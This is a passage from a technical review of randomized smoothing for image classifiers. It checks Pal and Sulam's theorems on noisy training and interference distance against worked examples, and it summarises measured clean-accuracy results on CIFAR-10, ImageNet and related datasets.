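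The remaining condition, that the data density is constant within the noise's reach, is the most important for real data. The proof uses h ∗ p_α for the noise-trained classifier, which is correct only under this condition. Positive density everywhere is not enough. For example, suppose the inputs lie on [−10, 10], the label is always 1 on [−6, −4] and [4, 6], and the data are three times as dense in these intervals, which are 8 apart, as elsewhere. With smoothing noise of half-width 2.2, voting alone erases both intervals, because each has length 2 and a majority requires 2.2. The excess is 43%. If the classifier is also trained with noise of half-width 0.4, a perfect learner extends each interval by 0.2 at both ends, because the denser side of a boundary expands. Each interval is then 2.4 long and survives the vote, and the excess falls to 2.9%.

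Noisy training is thus very useful in this example, even though the distance between the regions is almost four times the reach of the noise. The theorem still holds as an existence claim, because one can choose uniform data, but it does not show that a large interference distance makes noisy training harmful in general.

### Imperfect learning

Theorem G.1 extends the result to learners that make mistakes by allowing any score function g that stays within η of h ∗ p_α at every point. The balls now have equal radii, and the distance between them must be more than twice the reach of either noise. Wherever h ∗ p_α is within η of one half, g may be above or below one half, so the region it labels 1 lies between a smaller and a larger ball. Pal and Sulam state that, for every η below one half, the largest and the smallest excess over all permitted g are both higher with noisy training than without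 it.

The claim about the smallest excess is wrong. Take well-separated copies of the interval [−1, 1] with τ = 0.45, η = 0.1, uniform data and a smoothing noise of half-width 2.2. Without training noise, every permitted g labels the intervals correctly, but the vote outputs 0 on them, and the excess is 90% of their mass. With α = 1, the noisy average is still above 0.40 at a distance of 1.15 from the centre, so a permitted g may output 1 on [−1.15, 1.15]. This interval is long enough that the vote also outputs 1 on it, and the excess is only 15% of the original interval's mass.

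Even where both comparisons hold, they don't determine which choice suits a given network, because its errors may be close to the worst case under one training method and close to the best case under the other.

### What "tight" could mean

Pal and Sulam write that their upper bound is tight for the distributions of Theorem 4.1, and conclude that it is "the best one could hope for" without further assumptions. But they never evaluate the bound in the proof of the theorem, and "tight" could mean several things.

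Tightness could mean that the bound holds with equality when there is no noise. The contraction bound has this property, but the property is weak, because a bound a thousand times larger would also have it. The published form with one ball per region generally lacks it. For a disc of radius 1 in the middle of a square of side 10, with uniform data, the largest disc that fits in the background has a radius of 2.5, and the bound without noise is 0.77. Cutting the background into four quarters, each with its own disc, lowers the bound to 0.18.

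"Tight" could also mean that the bound and Δ depend on the noise in the same direction. They do for separated balls with locally uniform data. Every ball is convex, so the share of noise that stays inside it can only fall as the noise widens, and Δ never decreases when α or β grows. For this family, α = 0 therefore minimizes Δ as well as the bound.

The usual meaning is that the bound is numerically close to Δ. An interval is enough to test this.

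### The bound on an interval

On the interval [−1, 1], with τ = 0.3, uniform data density and both noise half-widths equal to 0.4, noisy training trims each end by 0.4 × 0.4/1.6 = 0.1. The vote changes nothing more, because the remaining length of 1.8 is well above half the window. The exact remaining half-width is therefore 0.9. A tenth of the interval's inputs change label, and each change raises the probability of error by 2τ = 0.6, so the excess error is 6% of the interval's mass.

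The bound instead requires a central part of the noise to fit inside the region. This part must contain 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of the noise for training, which gives a radius of 0.25, and half of the noise for the vote, which gives a radius of 0.2. Subtracting both radii from the half-width of 1 leaves 0.55, so the bound on the loss is 45% of the interval's mass.

In the table, α varies and β is fixed at 0.4. All percentages are shares of the interval's mass. The weighted bound gives each lost input a weight of 0.6 instead of 1.

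| α | Exact half-width | Exact excess | Bound's half-width | Bound | Weighted bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0.80 | 20% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 6% | 0.55 | 45% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 12% | 0.30 | 70% | 42% |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 18% | 0.05 | 95% | 57% |
| 1.7 | 0 | 60% | 0 | 100% | 60% |

At α = 0.4, weighting accounts for the drop from 45% to 27%, and the geometry accounts for the rest of the gap. The proof requires a whole ball of noise to fit inside the region, but near an end of the interval, half of the noise still lands inside. The weighted bound is exact in the last row, where noisy training has already removed the interval.

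No other value of τ brings the bound much closer to the exact excess. If α = β and the noise is narrow enough for the bound to stay below 100%, the unweighted bound is at least 6.9 times the exact excess for every τ. With certain labels, the exact excess is zero but the bound is still positive. The bound is similarly loose for the disc, where the exact loss in clean accuracy is 10.7% and the bound is 81%.

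These figures exclude the background, where the exact classifier loses no accuracy. The full bound also counts inputs next to the interval and at the edges of the domain as lost. For inputs uniform on [−10, 10], the exact Δ is 0.6% and the bound is 13.5%.

### The bound on a ball

Suppose the region is a ball of radius r, the noise is Gaussian, α = 0 and the labels are certain. In high dimensions, the vote shrinks the region to a ball of radius close to √(r² − dβ²), while the bound gives a radius close to r − β√d. The two agree at β = 0. They also agree, exactly and in every dimension, at the value of β where the ball vanishes, because the vote at the centre depends only on whether the noise is longer than r, which is the condition used in the proof.

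Between these points, the two radii differ most at β√d ≈ 0.71r, where the exact radius is 0.71r and the bound gives 0.29r. For small noise, the exact radius shrinks by about dβ²/(2r), which is quadratic in β, while the radius from the bound shrinks linearly.

The next table shows the effect on accuracy for r = 20 and d = 3,072, with inputs uniform inside the ball.

| β | Exact radius | Bound's radius | Inputs lost, exact | Inputs lost, bound |
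|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20.00 | 19.94 | 1.2% | 99.98% |
| 0.01 | 19.99 | 19.45 | 69% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 19.22 | 14.46 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 14.42 | 6.14 | 100% | 100% |

From β = 0.1 upwards, the bound is numerically close only because almost all of these inputs lie in the outer shell, where the vote loses them and the bound counts them as lost. If all inputs instead lay at a distance of 7 to 10 from the centre, the vote at β = 0.25 would lose none of them, but the bound would still count them all as lost.

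The bound can also be exact at a value below 100%. Consider an example on a line where the labels are certain, there is no training noise, and the smoothing noise has half-width 0.4. An interval of half-width 0.19 contains 30% of the inputs, and the other 70% lie within 0.8 of the centre of a distant interval of half-width 1. (A trace of data elsewhere satisfies the premise of positive density.) The vote misclassifies every input in the small interval and none in the large one, so Δ is 0.30. The bound also counts the small interval as lost and everything within 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 of the large interval's centre as kept, so it is also 0.30.

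The same holds for any share other than 30%. Without training noise, the mass inside the contracted balls is therefore not enough on its own to prove a smaller bound. This supports Pal and Sulam's claim that the bound is the best possible, but only in the sense that some separated regions attain it. For others with the same noise, the bound is many times too large.

### Flat boundaries

The bound is loosest on a half-space. Voting does not move a flat boundary, so with α = 0 the excess is zero for every β. The bound still discards all inputs within the median noise length of the boundary, which is 13.9 on either side in 3,072 dimensions with β = 0.25. This band widens as β grows, so the bound is not only too large but also increases with β, while the actual excess stays at zero.

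Much of this excess comes from counting noise in directions that cannot change the label. If a region is narrow in only k directions and unlimited in the others, the same proof works with only the noise in those k directions. The contraction for the vote is then about β√k instead of β√d. For a flat boundary, k = 1 and the proof gives a contraction of 0.67β, although the true value is zero.

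## Closely spaced regions and other cases where noisy training helps

Training noise can only shrink separated balls in uniformly distributed data. But it can merge nearby regions with label 1 into one larger region, which the smoothing vote may preserve even where it would erase the separate regions. Pal and Sulam show in Theorem 4.3 that this can lower the excess clean error. For some labels with a small maximum interference distance, some data density and some noise, there are positive levels α and β for which Δ(α,β) < Δ(0,β).

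### Two intervals with a narrow gap

The proof uses a single one-dimensional example. Inputs are uniformly distributed on [−0.25, 0.25]. They have label 1 on two intervals of length 0.23, separated by a gap from −0.02 to 0.02 where the label is 0. Points outside [−0.25, 0.25] also count as label 0, although no inputs occur there. The noise is uniform, and α and β are total widths in this example, so noise of width 0.1 moves an input by at most 0.05. The smoothing noise has width 0.93.

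Take training without noise first. The base classifier f₀ then outputs 1 on a total length of 0.46. The vote at x depends on the window of length 0.93 centred on x, and label 1 needs at least half of that window, or 0.465. Even a window that contains both intervals has only 0.46, a share of 49.5%. The vote therefore returns 0 everywhere and is wrong on every input with label 1, so

Δ(0, 0.93) = 0.46/0.5 = 0.92.

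Now add training noise of width 0.1. Pal and Sulam compute the noise-trained classifier by averaging the labels over a window of length 0.1 and cutting off at one half:

- At any point in the gap, the window contains the whole gap, which is 0.04 of label 0, and 0.06 of label 1. The average is 0.6, so the classifier outputs 1.
- At the outer end x = 0.25, the inner half of the window has label 1 and the outer half has label 0. The average is exactly one half, and ties go to label 1.
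- Beyond the outer ends, label 1 has less than half of the window.

The noise-trained classifier therefore outputs 1 on all of [−0.25, 0.25], a length of 0.5. A voting window centred on 0 contains this whole interval, which gives label 1 a share of 0.5/0.93 = 53.8%. At x = 0.25, the window runs from −0.215 to 0.715 and contains 0.465 of the interval, exactly half. The vote now returns 1 for every input and is wrong only in the gap:

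Δ(0.1, 0.93) = 0.04/0.5 = 0.08.

Each smoothed classifier gives every input the same label, and noisy training only changes that label from the rare one to the common one. The general part of the proof works the same way. It requires the vote to return 0 everywhere without noisy training and 1 on almost all inputs with it, and more than half of the data must have label 1.

### Widening the gap

The gap is itself a small region with label 0, and it closes when training noise erases that region. Uniform noise erases an interval when the noise's half-width exceeds the interval's length, so a gap of length g closes once α reaches 2g, which is 0.08 in the example.

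If α stays at 0.1 and the gap widens inside the same data interval, noisy training closes the gap only up to a width of 0.05. At 0.06, a window centred on the gap contains 0.06 of label 0 and only 0.04 of label 1, so noisy training changes nothing. The vote returns 0 everywhere and Δ is 0.88 either way. Pal and Sulam conclude that the interference distance "directly controls" whether noisy training helps.

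This is true for a fixed α, but more training noise can restore the benefit. With α = 0.12, the gap of 0.06 closes and Δ falls to 0.12. There is also an upper limit. If α exceeds 0.5 − g, twice the length of one interval, the window at an outer end contains too little of label 1 and the classifier loses the ends. For gaps of 0.04 or more, what remains is too short to survive the vote. Noisy training therefore helps when

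2g ≤ α ≤ 0.5 − g,

which is possible only for gaps up to 1/6. If the gap takes up more than a third of the data interval, no α helps at this β.

The theorem describes such cases by their maximum interference distance, the largest distance between any two regions. With more than two regions, this maximum can be misleading, because the distance between neighbours is what matters. Suppose the same total length of label 1 is divided into ten intervals of length 0.046, with nine equal gaps that add up to 0.04. The first and last intervals are now 0.408 apart, about ten times the original distance, but training noise of width 0.05 still fills every gap, and Δ again falls from 0.92 to 0.08.

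Pal and Sulam also argue that regions that together hold more than half of the data can't be far apart in a bounded domain. That holds for uniform data, but other distributions can concentrate many inputs in a small region. For example, two short intervals at opposite ends of the domain could each hold 45% of the data.

### Labels where there are no inputs

The failure without noisy training depends on the labels the classifier assigns where there is no data. An input at 0.25 gets half of its votes from points beyond 0.25, where no inputs occur and a Bayes classifier may output any label. If it outputs 1 everywhere outside [−0.25, 0.25], it outputs 0 only in the gap. Label 1 then gets at least 0.89/0.93 = 95.7% of every vote, and Δ is 0.08 without noisy training.

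It would also help if f₀ extended label 1 by much less, such as 0.0025 beyond each end. The total length would reach 0.465, the vote would return 1 on [−0.2125, 0.2125], and Δ would be 0.23 instead of 0.92. f₀ could plausibly extend label 1 outwards, since the nearest inputs on both sides have that label. But real networks do not reliably label noisy inputs in a way that helps. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, most classes had zero accuracy at β = 0.25.

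Noisy training determines some of these labels, but the formula h ∗ p_α does not account for this because it treats the empty space beyond 0.25 as if it held inputs with label 0. Empty space has no weight in the noisy posterior, so a noisy input just beyond 0.25 must have come from inside the data interval, most likely from a point with label 1. The noise-trained classifier therefore outputs 1 there too.

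The next table compares the two formulas for a gap of 0.04 and β = 0.93. Points that no noisy training input can reach count as label 0.

| Training width α | Δ with h ∗ p_α | Δ with the noisy posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

In the last row, the training noise equals the smoothing noise. Under h ∗ p_α, label 1 covers a length of at most 0.46 in a window of length 0.93, which is less than half, so the base classifier outputs 0 everywhere and Δ returns to 0.92. Under the noisy posterior, only the part of the window inside the data interval counts, and at least 91% of that part has label 1 for every x in the interval. The classifier outputs 1 everywhere a noisy input can reach, out to ±0.715, so every vote on the data is for label 1 and Δ is 0.08. The example therefore does not show that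 training at α = β is worse than training with less noise.

The row for α = 0.02 shows that training noise can help without closing the gap. This noise is much too narrow to close it, but it extends label 1 by 0.01 at each outer end, which is enough for the vote to return 1 on [−0.22, 0.22]. The benefit therefore continues past the gap width at which Pal and Sulam calculate that it ends. With α = 0.1 and a gap of 0.06, Δ is 0.16 instead of 0.88. With a gap of 0.10, it is 0.40 instead of 0.80. The benefit ends only when the gap exceeds 0.135.

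### A version with data on both sides

Making the inputs uniform on [−1, 1], with the same two intervals of label 1 and label 0 everywhere else, fixes the example. Inputs now surround the intervals, so clean training determines the labels that matter, and the two formulas agree near the intervals. Without noisy training, the vote at β = 0.93 assigns label 0 to both intervals, and Δ is 0.46/2 = 0.23. With noisy training at α = 0.1, the classifier assigns label 1 to the gap as well, the vote returns label 1 on all of [−0.25, 0.25], and Δ is 0.04/2 = 0.02.

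This confirms Theorem 4.3 and supports Pal and Sulam's further claim that α = β need not be best. With α = 0.93, the noise-trained classifier outputs 0 everywhere and Δ is 0.23, no better than without noisy training. Their limit on the gap also holds here, since at α = 0.1 the benefit ends when the gap exceeds 0.05.

Whether noisy training helps also depends on β:

| Smoothing width β | Δ without noisy training | Δ with α = 0.1 |
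|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

At β = 0.05, the vote alone keeps the gap, so filling it in training only adds errors. At 0.3, the vote alone fills the gap. At 0.6, it also trims 0.04 from each outer end of the two intervals, but it leaves the ends of the merged interval in place. At 0.93, the vote erases the two intervals but not the merged one. Above 1, it erases the merged interval too. Noisy training therefore helps only in a range of β, and it helps most just before the merged interval also disappears.

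Pal and Sulam present the theorem as extending to any number of dimensions, but their proof checks its conditions only on the one-dimensional example. The extension is simple with Gaussian noise. If the label depends on the first coordinate as above and the other coordinates are independent of the first, noise in those other coordinates has no effect on the label. Gaussian noise closes the gap when its standard deviation reaches about 0.74 times the gap's length, or 0.03 here. With standard deviations of 0.05 in training and 0.335 in the vote, Δ falls from 0.23 to about 0.12. The improvement is smaller than with uniform noise because the vote shrinks the merged interval to [−0.152, 0.152].

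### One isolated region

Noisy training helped two dense intervals that were 8 apart, and it can also help when there is only one region. Suppose the inputs lie on [−10, 10] and have label 1 on [−1, 1] and label 0 elsewhere, with the data three times as dense on [−1, 1]. The interval has a relative weight of 3 × 2 = 6 and the rest a weight of 18, so label 1 has 6/24 = 25% of the inputs. The smoothing noise is uniform with half-width 2.2. (From here on, noise levels for intervals are half-widths again, unless stated otherwise.)

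Without noisy training, label 1 occupies a length of 2, but needs 2.2 to win a vote. The region vanishes and Δ is 0.25.

Training noise of half-width 0.4 moves each boundary outwards by 0.2, as at the flat boundary with the same density ratio. The noise-trained classifier therefore outputs 1 on [−1.2, 1.2], a region of length 2.4 that remains after the vote. At the new end, x = 1.2, the part of this region from −1.0 to 1.2 fills exactly half the voting window, so the vote does not move the boundary. The only errors are on the two added strips, which have a total length of 0.4 and a relative weight of 0.4. Thus Δ = 0.4/24 ≈ 0.017.

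At this density ratio, each boundary moves by half the training half-width until the region disappears:

| Training half-width | Noise-trained region | Region after the vote | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | none | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | [−1.05, 1.05] | none | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | [−1.1, 1.1] | [−1.1, 1.1] | 0.008 |
| 0.4 | [−1.2, 1.2] | [−1.2, 1.2] | 0.017 |
| 2.2 | [−2.1, 2.1] | [−2.1, 2.1] | 0.092 |
| 4 | [−3, 3] | [−3, 3] | 0.167 |
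| 4.1 | none | none | 0.25 |

The best training noise is the smallest amount that lets the region survive smoothing. With more noise, the classifier misclassifies additional strips of inputs with label 0, until the noise is so wide that the surrounding inputs outweigh the dense interval everywhere. Training at α = β gives a much lower error than training without noise, but eleven times the error of training at half-width 0.2.

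The formula h ∗ p_α predicts no benefit here, since it leaves the boundaries at −1 and 1 for every training half-width up to 2 and removes the region for larger half-widths. It would be correct if the density were uniform. Label 1 would then have 10% of the inputs, and Δ would be 0.10 whatever the training noise. The entire benefit comes from the non-uniform density, through the same expansion that Mohapatra and colleagues describe for compact classes.

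Density can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the data are three times as dense outside [−1, 1] as inside, and the smoothing half-width is reduced to 1.8. The vote alone keeps the interval, because its length of 2 is more than 1.8. Training noise of half-width 0.4 moves each boundary inwards by 0.2, which shortens the interval to 1.6. The vote then removes it, and Δ rises from 0 to 0.036.

### Spacing and density together

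Both factors appear in the condition for closing a gap. Let a gap of length g with label 0 lie between two intervals of label 1, and let the data be D times as dense in the gap as in the intervals. A training window of total width α centred on the gap contains α − g of label 1, with weight 1 per unit length, and g of label 0, with weight D. If the intervals are long enough to fill the rest of the window, label 1 wins when

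α ≥ (1 + D)·g.

With equal densities, this is the earlier condition α ≥ 2g. If the gap is almost empty, α only needs to reach about g. If the gap is three times as dense as the intervals, α has to reach 4g.

For the version on [−1, 1] with a gap of 0.04, tripling the density in the gap therefore raises the required width from 0.08 to 0.16. At α = 0.1, noisy training now widens the gap from 0.04 to 0.09 instead of closing it. The vote at width 0.93 then returns 0 everywhere, as it does without noisy training, and Δ is 0.22 in both cases. At α = 0.2, the gap closes and Δ falls to 0.058. The spacing is the same throughout, so the interference distance alone does not determine how much training noise is needed or whether a given amount helps.

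### Discs placed at random

Pal and Sulam also tested the effect of spacing on computer-generated regions in two dimensions. The domain is a square with sides of length 100, and the regions with label 1 are discs of radius 10. For each arrangement, they drew 500 centres one at a time, uniformly at random, and kept a disc only if its centre was more than ζ + 20 from the centres of all discs already placed, where ζ is the required spacing between discs. They generated several arrangements for each ζ.

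For each spacing and each of several values of β, they plot Δ(α,β) − Δ(0,β) as α rises from 0 to 20. Where a curve falls below zero, noisy training lowers the clean error. At the largest spacing, no curve falls below zero for any β they tried, so α = 0 is best. At smaller spacings, noisy training starts to help as β increases. The two-interval example depends on β in the same way, because filling a gap lowers accuracy immediately and gives a net gain only when the vote would otherwise remove much of the surrounding region.

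The scale of the spacing is not entirely clear. The arrangements that Pal and Sulam draw have spacings of 0, 10, 20 and 30, but their text gives the large spacing as ζ = 3, which may be a slip for 30. A direct calculation shows how close the discs have to be, assuming uniform data and noise that is uniform on a disc. The most favourable place for filling a gap is the point midway between three discs that are all as close as the spacing allows:

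- At a spacing of 8, label 1 covers about 52% of the area within distance 19 of that point, so training noise can fill the gap there.
- At a spacing of 10, label 1 covers at most about 46%, whatever the radius up to 20. Training noise in this range can then only shrink the discs.

By this calculation, a spacing of 10 is too large for noisy training to help, even though the noise can reach well into the neighbouring discs. Of the four spacings in the drawings, noisy training could help only at 0.

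The experiment changes the share of the square with label 1 as well as the spacing. At ζ = 0, randomly placed discs cover roughly half of the square. At ζ = 30, the disc centres must be more than 50 apart, so at most eight fit in the square and label 1 covers no more than about a quarter of it. Wide noise favours whichever label is more common nearby, so part of the difference between spacings may come from the lower share of label 1. Keeping the number of discs fixed and moving them apart in a larger domain would separate the two effects.

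The plotted errors also use h ∗ p_α as the noise-trained classifier, so they show what follows from that formula, not whether it describes a trained network. With uniform data, the formula is accurate in the interior of the square but not near its edges, where part of the noise window contains no data. At α = 20, points whose noise window crosses an edge make up 64% of the square.

Noisy training can help even when regions are not closely spaced. The isolated interval has no neighbours, yet the right amount of training noise lowers its error from 25% to under 1%. A benefit from noisy training is therefore weak evidence for Pal and Sulam's inference that photographs have closely spaced regions. They base it on a resemblance between the curves for closely spaced discs and those for photographs, where some noisy training always lowered the error.

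## Measured clean accuracy with and without noisy training

Nobody knows the class probabilities or ideal decision regions for photographs, so the only way to find the excess clean error Δ is to train networks and count their mistakes. Most experiments train either without noise (α = 0) or with the same noise level used in voting (α = β). Clean accuracy falls in both cases as β rises, but with α = 0 it collapses at noise levels where a network trained with noise still classifies most images correctly.

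### Equal noise in training and voting

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports the usual reference figures. They are certified accuracies at radius zero, so an abstention counts as an error. The CIFAR-10 figures cover all 10,000 test images, but the ImageNet figures cover only 500, so each ImageNet figure has a standard error of about two percentage points.

Calculating Δ also requires the accuracy of a network trained and used without noise. Mohapatra and colleagues tested such networks, released by Cohen and colleagues, but report accuracy by class. On CIFAR-10, the lowest class accuracy is 78%, the third-lowest 88%, the median 91%, the third-highest 93% and the highest 96%. The ten classes have equal numbers of test images, so overall accuracy is the average of the ten class accuracies, which must be between about 88% and 91% given these values.

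On ImageNet, per-class accuracy ranges from 14% to 100%, with quartiles of 66%, 78% and 88%. Overall accuracy could therefore be anywhere between 62% and 83%. It would be 72% if the classes were spread evenly between each adjacent pair of these values, but it is probably somewhat higher, because few classes are likely to be near 14%. The ImageNet column for Δ uses 72%, so its values are rough.

| α = β | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Δ in points | ImageNet accuracy | Δ in points |
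|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88–91% | 0 | about 72% | 0 |
| 0.12 | 83% | 5–8 | – | – |
| 0.25 | 77% | 11–14 | 67% | about 5 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 22–25 | 57% | about 15 |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41–44 | 44% | about 28 |

Mohapatra and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with noise levels up to β = 3. They report the average certified radius over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero, and the average over correctly classified images only. Dividing the first by the second gives the smoothed classifier's accuracy, which is 0.42/0.56 = 75% at β = 0.25. The results for the four noise levels in the table are within two percentage points of the 2019 figures. Accuracy then falls to 35% at β = 1.5, 27% at β = 2 and 18% at β = 3, compared with 10% for random guessing.

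Among correctly labelled images, the average radius keeps growing with more noise, from 0.80 at β = 0.5 to 1.80 at β = 3. But the average over all images falls from 0.51 at β = 0.5 to 0.50 at β = 1 and 0.32 at β = 3, because the classifier gets many more images wrong. Raising β from 0.5 to 1 therefore lowers clean accuracy by 17 points without increasing the average radius over all images. Using β = 1 is worthwhile only for someone who needs large radii on particular images.

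### Voting without noisy training

Mohapatra and colleagues also smoothed the networks that had never seen noise. The table gives class accuracies in percent.

| β, with α = 0 | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 third-highest | CIFAR-10 highest | ImageNet median | ImageNet upper quartile | ImageNet highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 93 | 96 | 78 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 10 | 20 | 82 |
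| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

Without noisy training, at least eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes have zero accuracy at β = 0.25. Overall accuracy is therefore at most 14%, even if the ninth class does as well as the best one. This makes the drop in clean accuracy, Δ, at least 73 points, compared with 11 to 14 points when the training noise matches the smoothing noise (α = β). On ImageNet at the same noise level, the per-class results imply an overall accuracy between 8% and 29% without noisy training, while the noise-trained network reaches 67%.

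The high accuracy of a single class is a symptom of the same failure. At β = 0.5, one CIFAR-10 class has 98% accuracy and at least eight have 0%, as happens when the smoothed classifier gives almost every image the same label. At β = 0.12, the lowest class accuracy is already 0% and the highest is 100%.

These results rule out training without noise (α = 0) as practical advice for such networks, even though the contraction bound, which assumes an ideal base classifier, is always lowest at α = 0. Comparing α = 0 with α = β does not show that matching training noise to smoothing noise is best, because another level of training noise could do better than both.

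### Differences between classes

Noisy training prevents the collapse, but the classes still lose accuracy at different rates. In Mohapatra and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with α = β, accuracy at a noise level of 0.12 was 67% for "cat" and 92% for "automobile". At a noise level of 1, it was 22% for "cat" and 68% for "ship". They conclude that smoothing favours some classes over others, which they regard as a fairness problem.

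The same noise usually lowers accuracy more for a class that is already harder to recognise, so a wider gap does not prove bias against that class. This can be checked with odds, the number of right answers per wrong answer. Without noise, the worst class has odds of 78/22 ≈ 3.5 and the best has 96/4 = 24. At a noise level of 0.25, the worst class falls to 55.4%, or odds of 1.24, so noise has divided its odds by about 2.9. If noise divides the best class's odds by the same factor, they fall to 8.4, which gives a predicted accuracy of 89.4%, close to the measured 89.2%.

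The next table repeats this calculation for every noise level. The measured values are averages over several training runs.

| α = β | Worst class, measured | Best class, measured | Best class, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 89% |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 83% |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 64% |
| 1.50 | 9.8% | 61.2% | 42% |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 28% |
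| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 8% |

Up to a noise level of 0.5, the gap is about the size expected if noise made all classes harder to the same degree. At noise levels of 1 and above, the best class does much better than this assumption predicts, so the classifier seems biased towards certain labels. This fits Mohapatra and colleagues' argument that training with high noise can expand some classes until they dominate the rest. The calculation is only a rough test, because the best class is not the same at every noise level.

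### More noisy copies per image

Ordinary noisy training uses one noisy copy of each image at a time. Mohapatra and colleagues tested whether this causes the gap by training CIFAR-10 networks on 10, 25 or 50 noisy copies per image. Each entry gives the accuracy of the worst and best classes in percent.

| Copies per image | α = β = 0.12 | α = β = 0.25 | α = β = 0.50 | α = β = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
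| 1 | 67, 94 | 55, 90 | 46, 84 | 22, 73 |
| 10 | 76, 96 | 68, 92 | 51, 84 | 28, 74 |
| 25 | 78, 96 | 65, 93 | 52, 81 | 27, 72 |
| 50 | 68, 97 | 48, 84 | 0, 87 | 3, 64 |

Using 10 copies raises accuracy on the worst class by 5 to 13 points and hardly changes it on the best class. Increasing the number of copies from 10 to 25 makes little further difference. With 50 copies, accuracy on the worst class is much lower than with 10, and at a noise level of 0.5 the network never recognises that class.

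If the noise is fresh each time, a single copy already gives an unbiased estimate of the average loss under noise. Extra copies make the estimate less variable but do not change the ideal solution. It therefore does not follow, as Mohapatra and colleagues conclude, that extra copies help by reducing bias, or that the failure at 50 copies is a sign of a fundamental problem with noisy training. Training with 50 copies has the same objective as training with 10, so the failure more likely comes from the optimisation, for example from settings that suited fewer copies. The improvement from 1 copy to 10 likewise suggests that part of the measured Δ is due to imperfect training and not to the noise itself.

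### Four datasets

Gao and colleagues compared smoothed networks with and without noisy training on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They used a small network for MNIST and residual networks of 20 to 110 layers for the others, and took 10,000 votes per image. They measured clean accuracy on training and test images, and accuracy under an attack designed for smoothed classifiers.

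On all four datasets, clean accuracy drops sharply at a lower noise level without noisy training than with it. Without noisy training, clean accuracy declines just as β becomes large enough for the vote to resist the attack, so the range of β that gives both high clean accuracy and resistance to the attack is narrow.

When α = β, clean accuracy on test images falls steadily as the noise increases. Accuracy under attack first rises because the vote becomes more stable, then falls because it cannot exceed the declining clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues conclude that smoothing reduces clean accuracy too much before it makes the classifier satisfactorily robust.

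They also find that the gap between training and test accuracy narrows as noise increases. They connect this with their theorem that noisy training can reproduce fewer labelings of the training points, which should reduce overfitting. But both accuracies fall as the gap narrows. A smaller gap does not make up for a higher clean error, since even a classifier that ignores its input has no gap.

Gao and colleagues also tested noise-trained networks without the vote. Under attack, these were often about as accurate as their smoothed versions, especially at low noise levels, so noisy training seems to provide much of the practical robustness by itself, though only the vote provides a certificate. The comparison is not quite even, because they used a standard attack on the networks without a vote and the specialised one on the smoothed networks.

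### Random labels

To test the theorem more directly, Gao and colleagues gave every MNIST image a random digit as its label. A network can fit such labels only by memorising individual images, because similar images have unrelated labels. They trained for 200 passes through the data, removed a standard safeguard against overfitting, and repeated this 30 times with new labels.

When trained without noise, the network memorised all the training labels every time. When trained with noise, it memorised a smaller share, which fell steadily as α rose. Smoothing the noise-trained network always lowered this share further. Accuracy on test images stayed at about 10%, the rate expected from guessing, because there was nothing to learn.

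Gao and colleagues see this as confirmation that noisy training reduces the number of labelings a network can reproduce. The result is in the direction their theorem predicts, but the experiment does not locate the theorem's threshold, because the theorem concerns a perfect learner. A real network can also fail to reproduce a labeling because noise slows its training, and the noise-trained networks still had higher losses than the others after 200 passes.

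The experiment is also a poor guide to clean error on real labels, because neighbouring MNIST images mostly show the same digit.

### Training for larger certified radii

Researchers have since proposed many changes to noisy training, mostly to increase the average certified radius (ACR), which counts misclassified inputs as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show that a higher ACR often comes with a higher clean error. Of the 13 papers they reviewed from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024, ten claimed the best results so far with a customised model. Seven of those ten based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

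The problem lies in the formula for the radius, β·Φ⁻¹(p). Its slope is about 2.5β at a vote share of p = 0.5, 38β at 0.99 and 297β at 0.999. Raising an input's share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76β to its radius. That is as much as turning an input with no correct votes into one with a correct share of 78%. The first change leaves clean error as it was, while the second corrects a mistake. (For shares near one half, Sun and colleagues describe the slope as close to zero, which is too low but does not affect their argument.)

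In an extreme case with two equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer is right on half of the inputs. On those inputs it gets the largest radius that 100,000 votes can establish, about 3.81β, so its ACR is 1.91β. This is higher than the ACR of about 1.26β for a classifier that gets 90% correct votes on every input, even though the constant classifier has a clean error of 50% and the other has none.

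Sun and colleagues compared plain noisy training with five methods that raise ACR. SmoothAdv adds adversarial attacks to the noisy training images, and MACER maximises certified radii directly. Consistency rewards a network for giving the same answer under different noise, SmoothMix adjusts the network's confidence, and CAT-RS uses different losses for easy and hard images. The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with α = β. The last row is Sun and colleagues' own method, designed to concentrate on easy images.

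| Training method | Clean accuracy at 0.25 | at 0.50 | at 1.00 | ACR at 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noisy training | 81.3% | 68.7% | 51.5% | 0.534 |
| MACER | 78.7% | 64.7% | 39.5% | 0.760 |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4% | 65.3% | 43.7% | 0.790 |
| Consistency | 75.8% | 64.1% | 45.7% | 0.757 |
| SmoothMix | 77.1% | 60.6% | 42.4% | 0.788 |
| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 62.3% | 43.2% | 0.815 |
| Easy images only | 76.6% | 59.3% | 42.0% | 0.844 |

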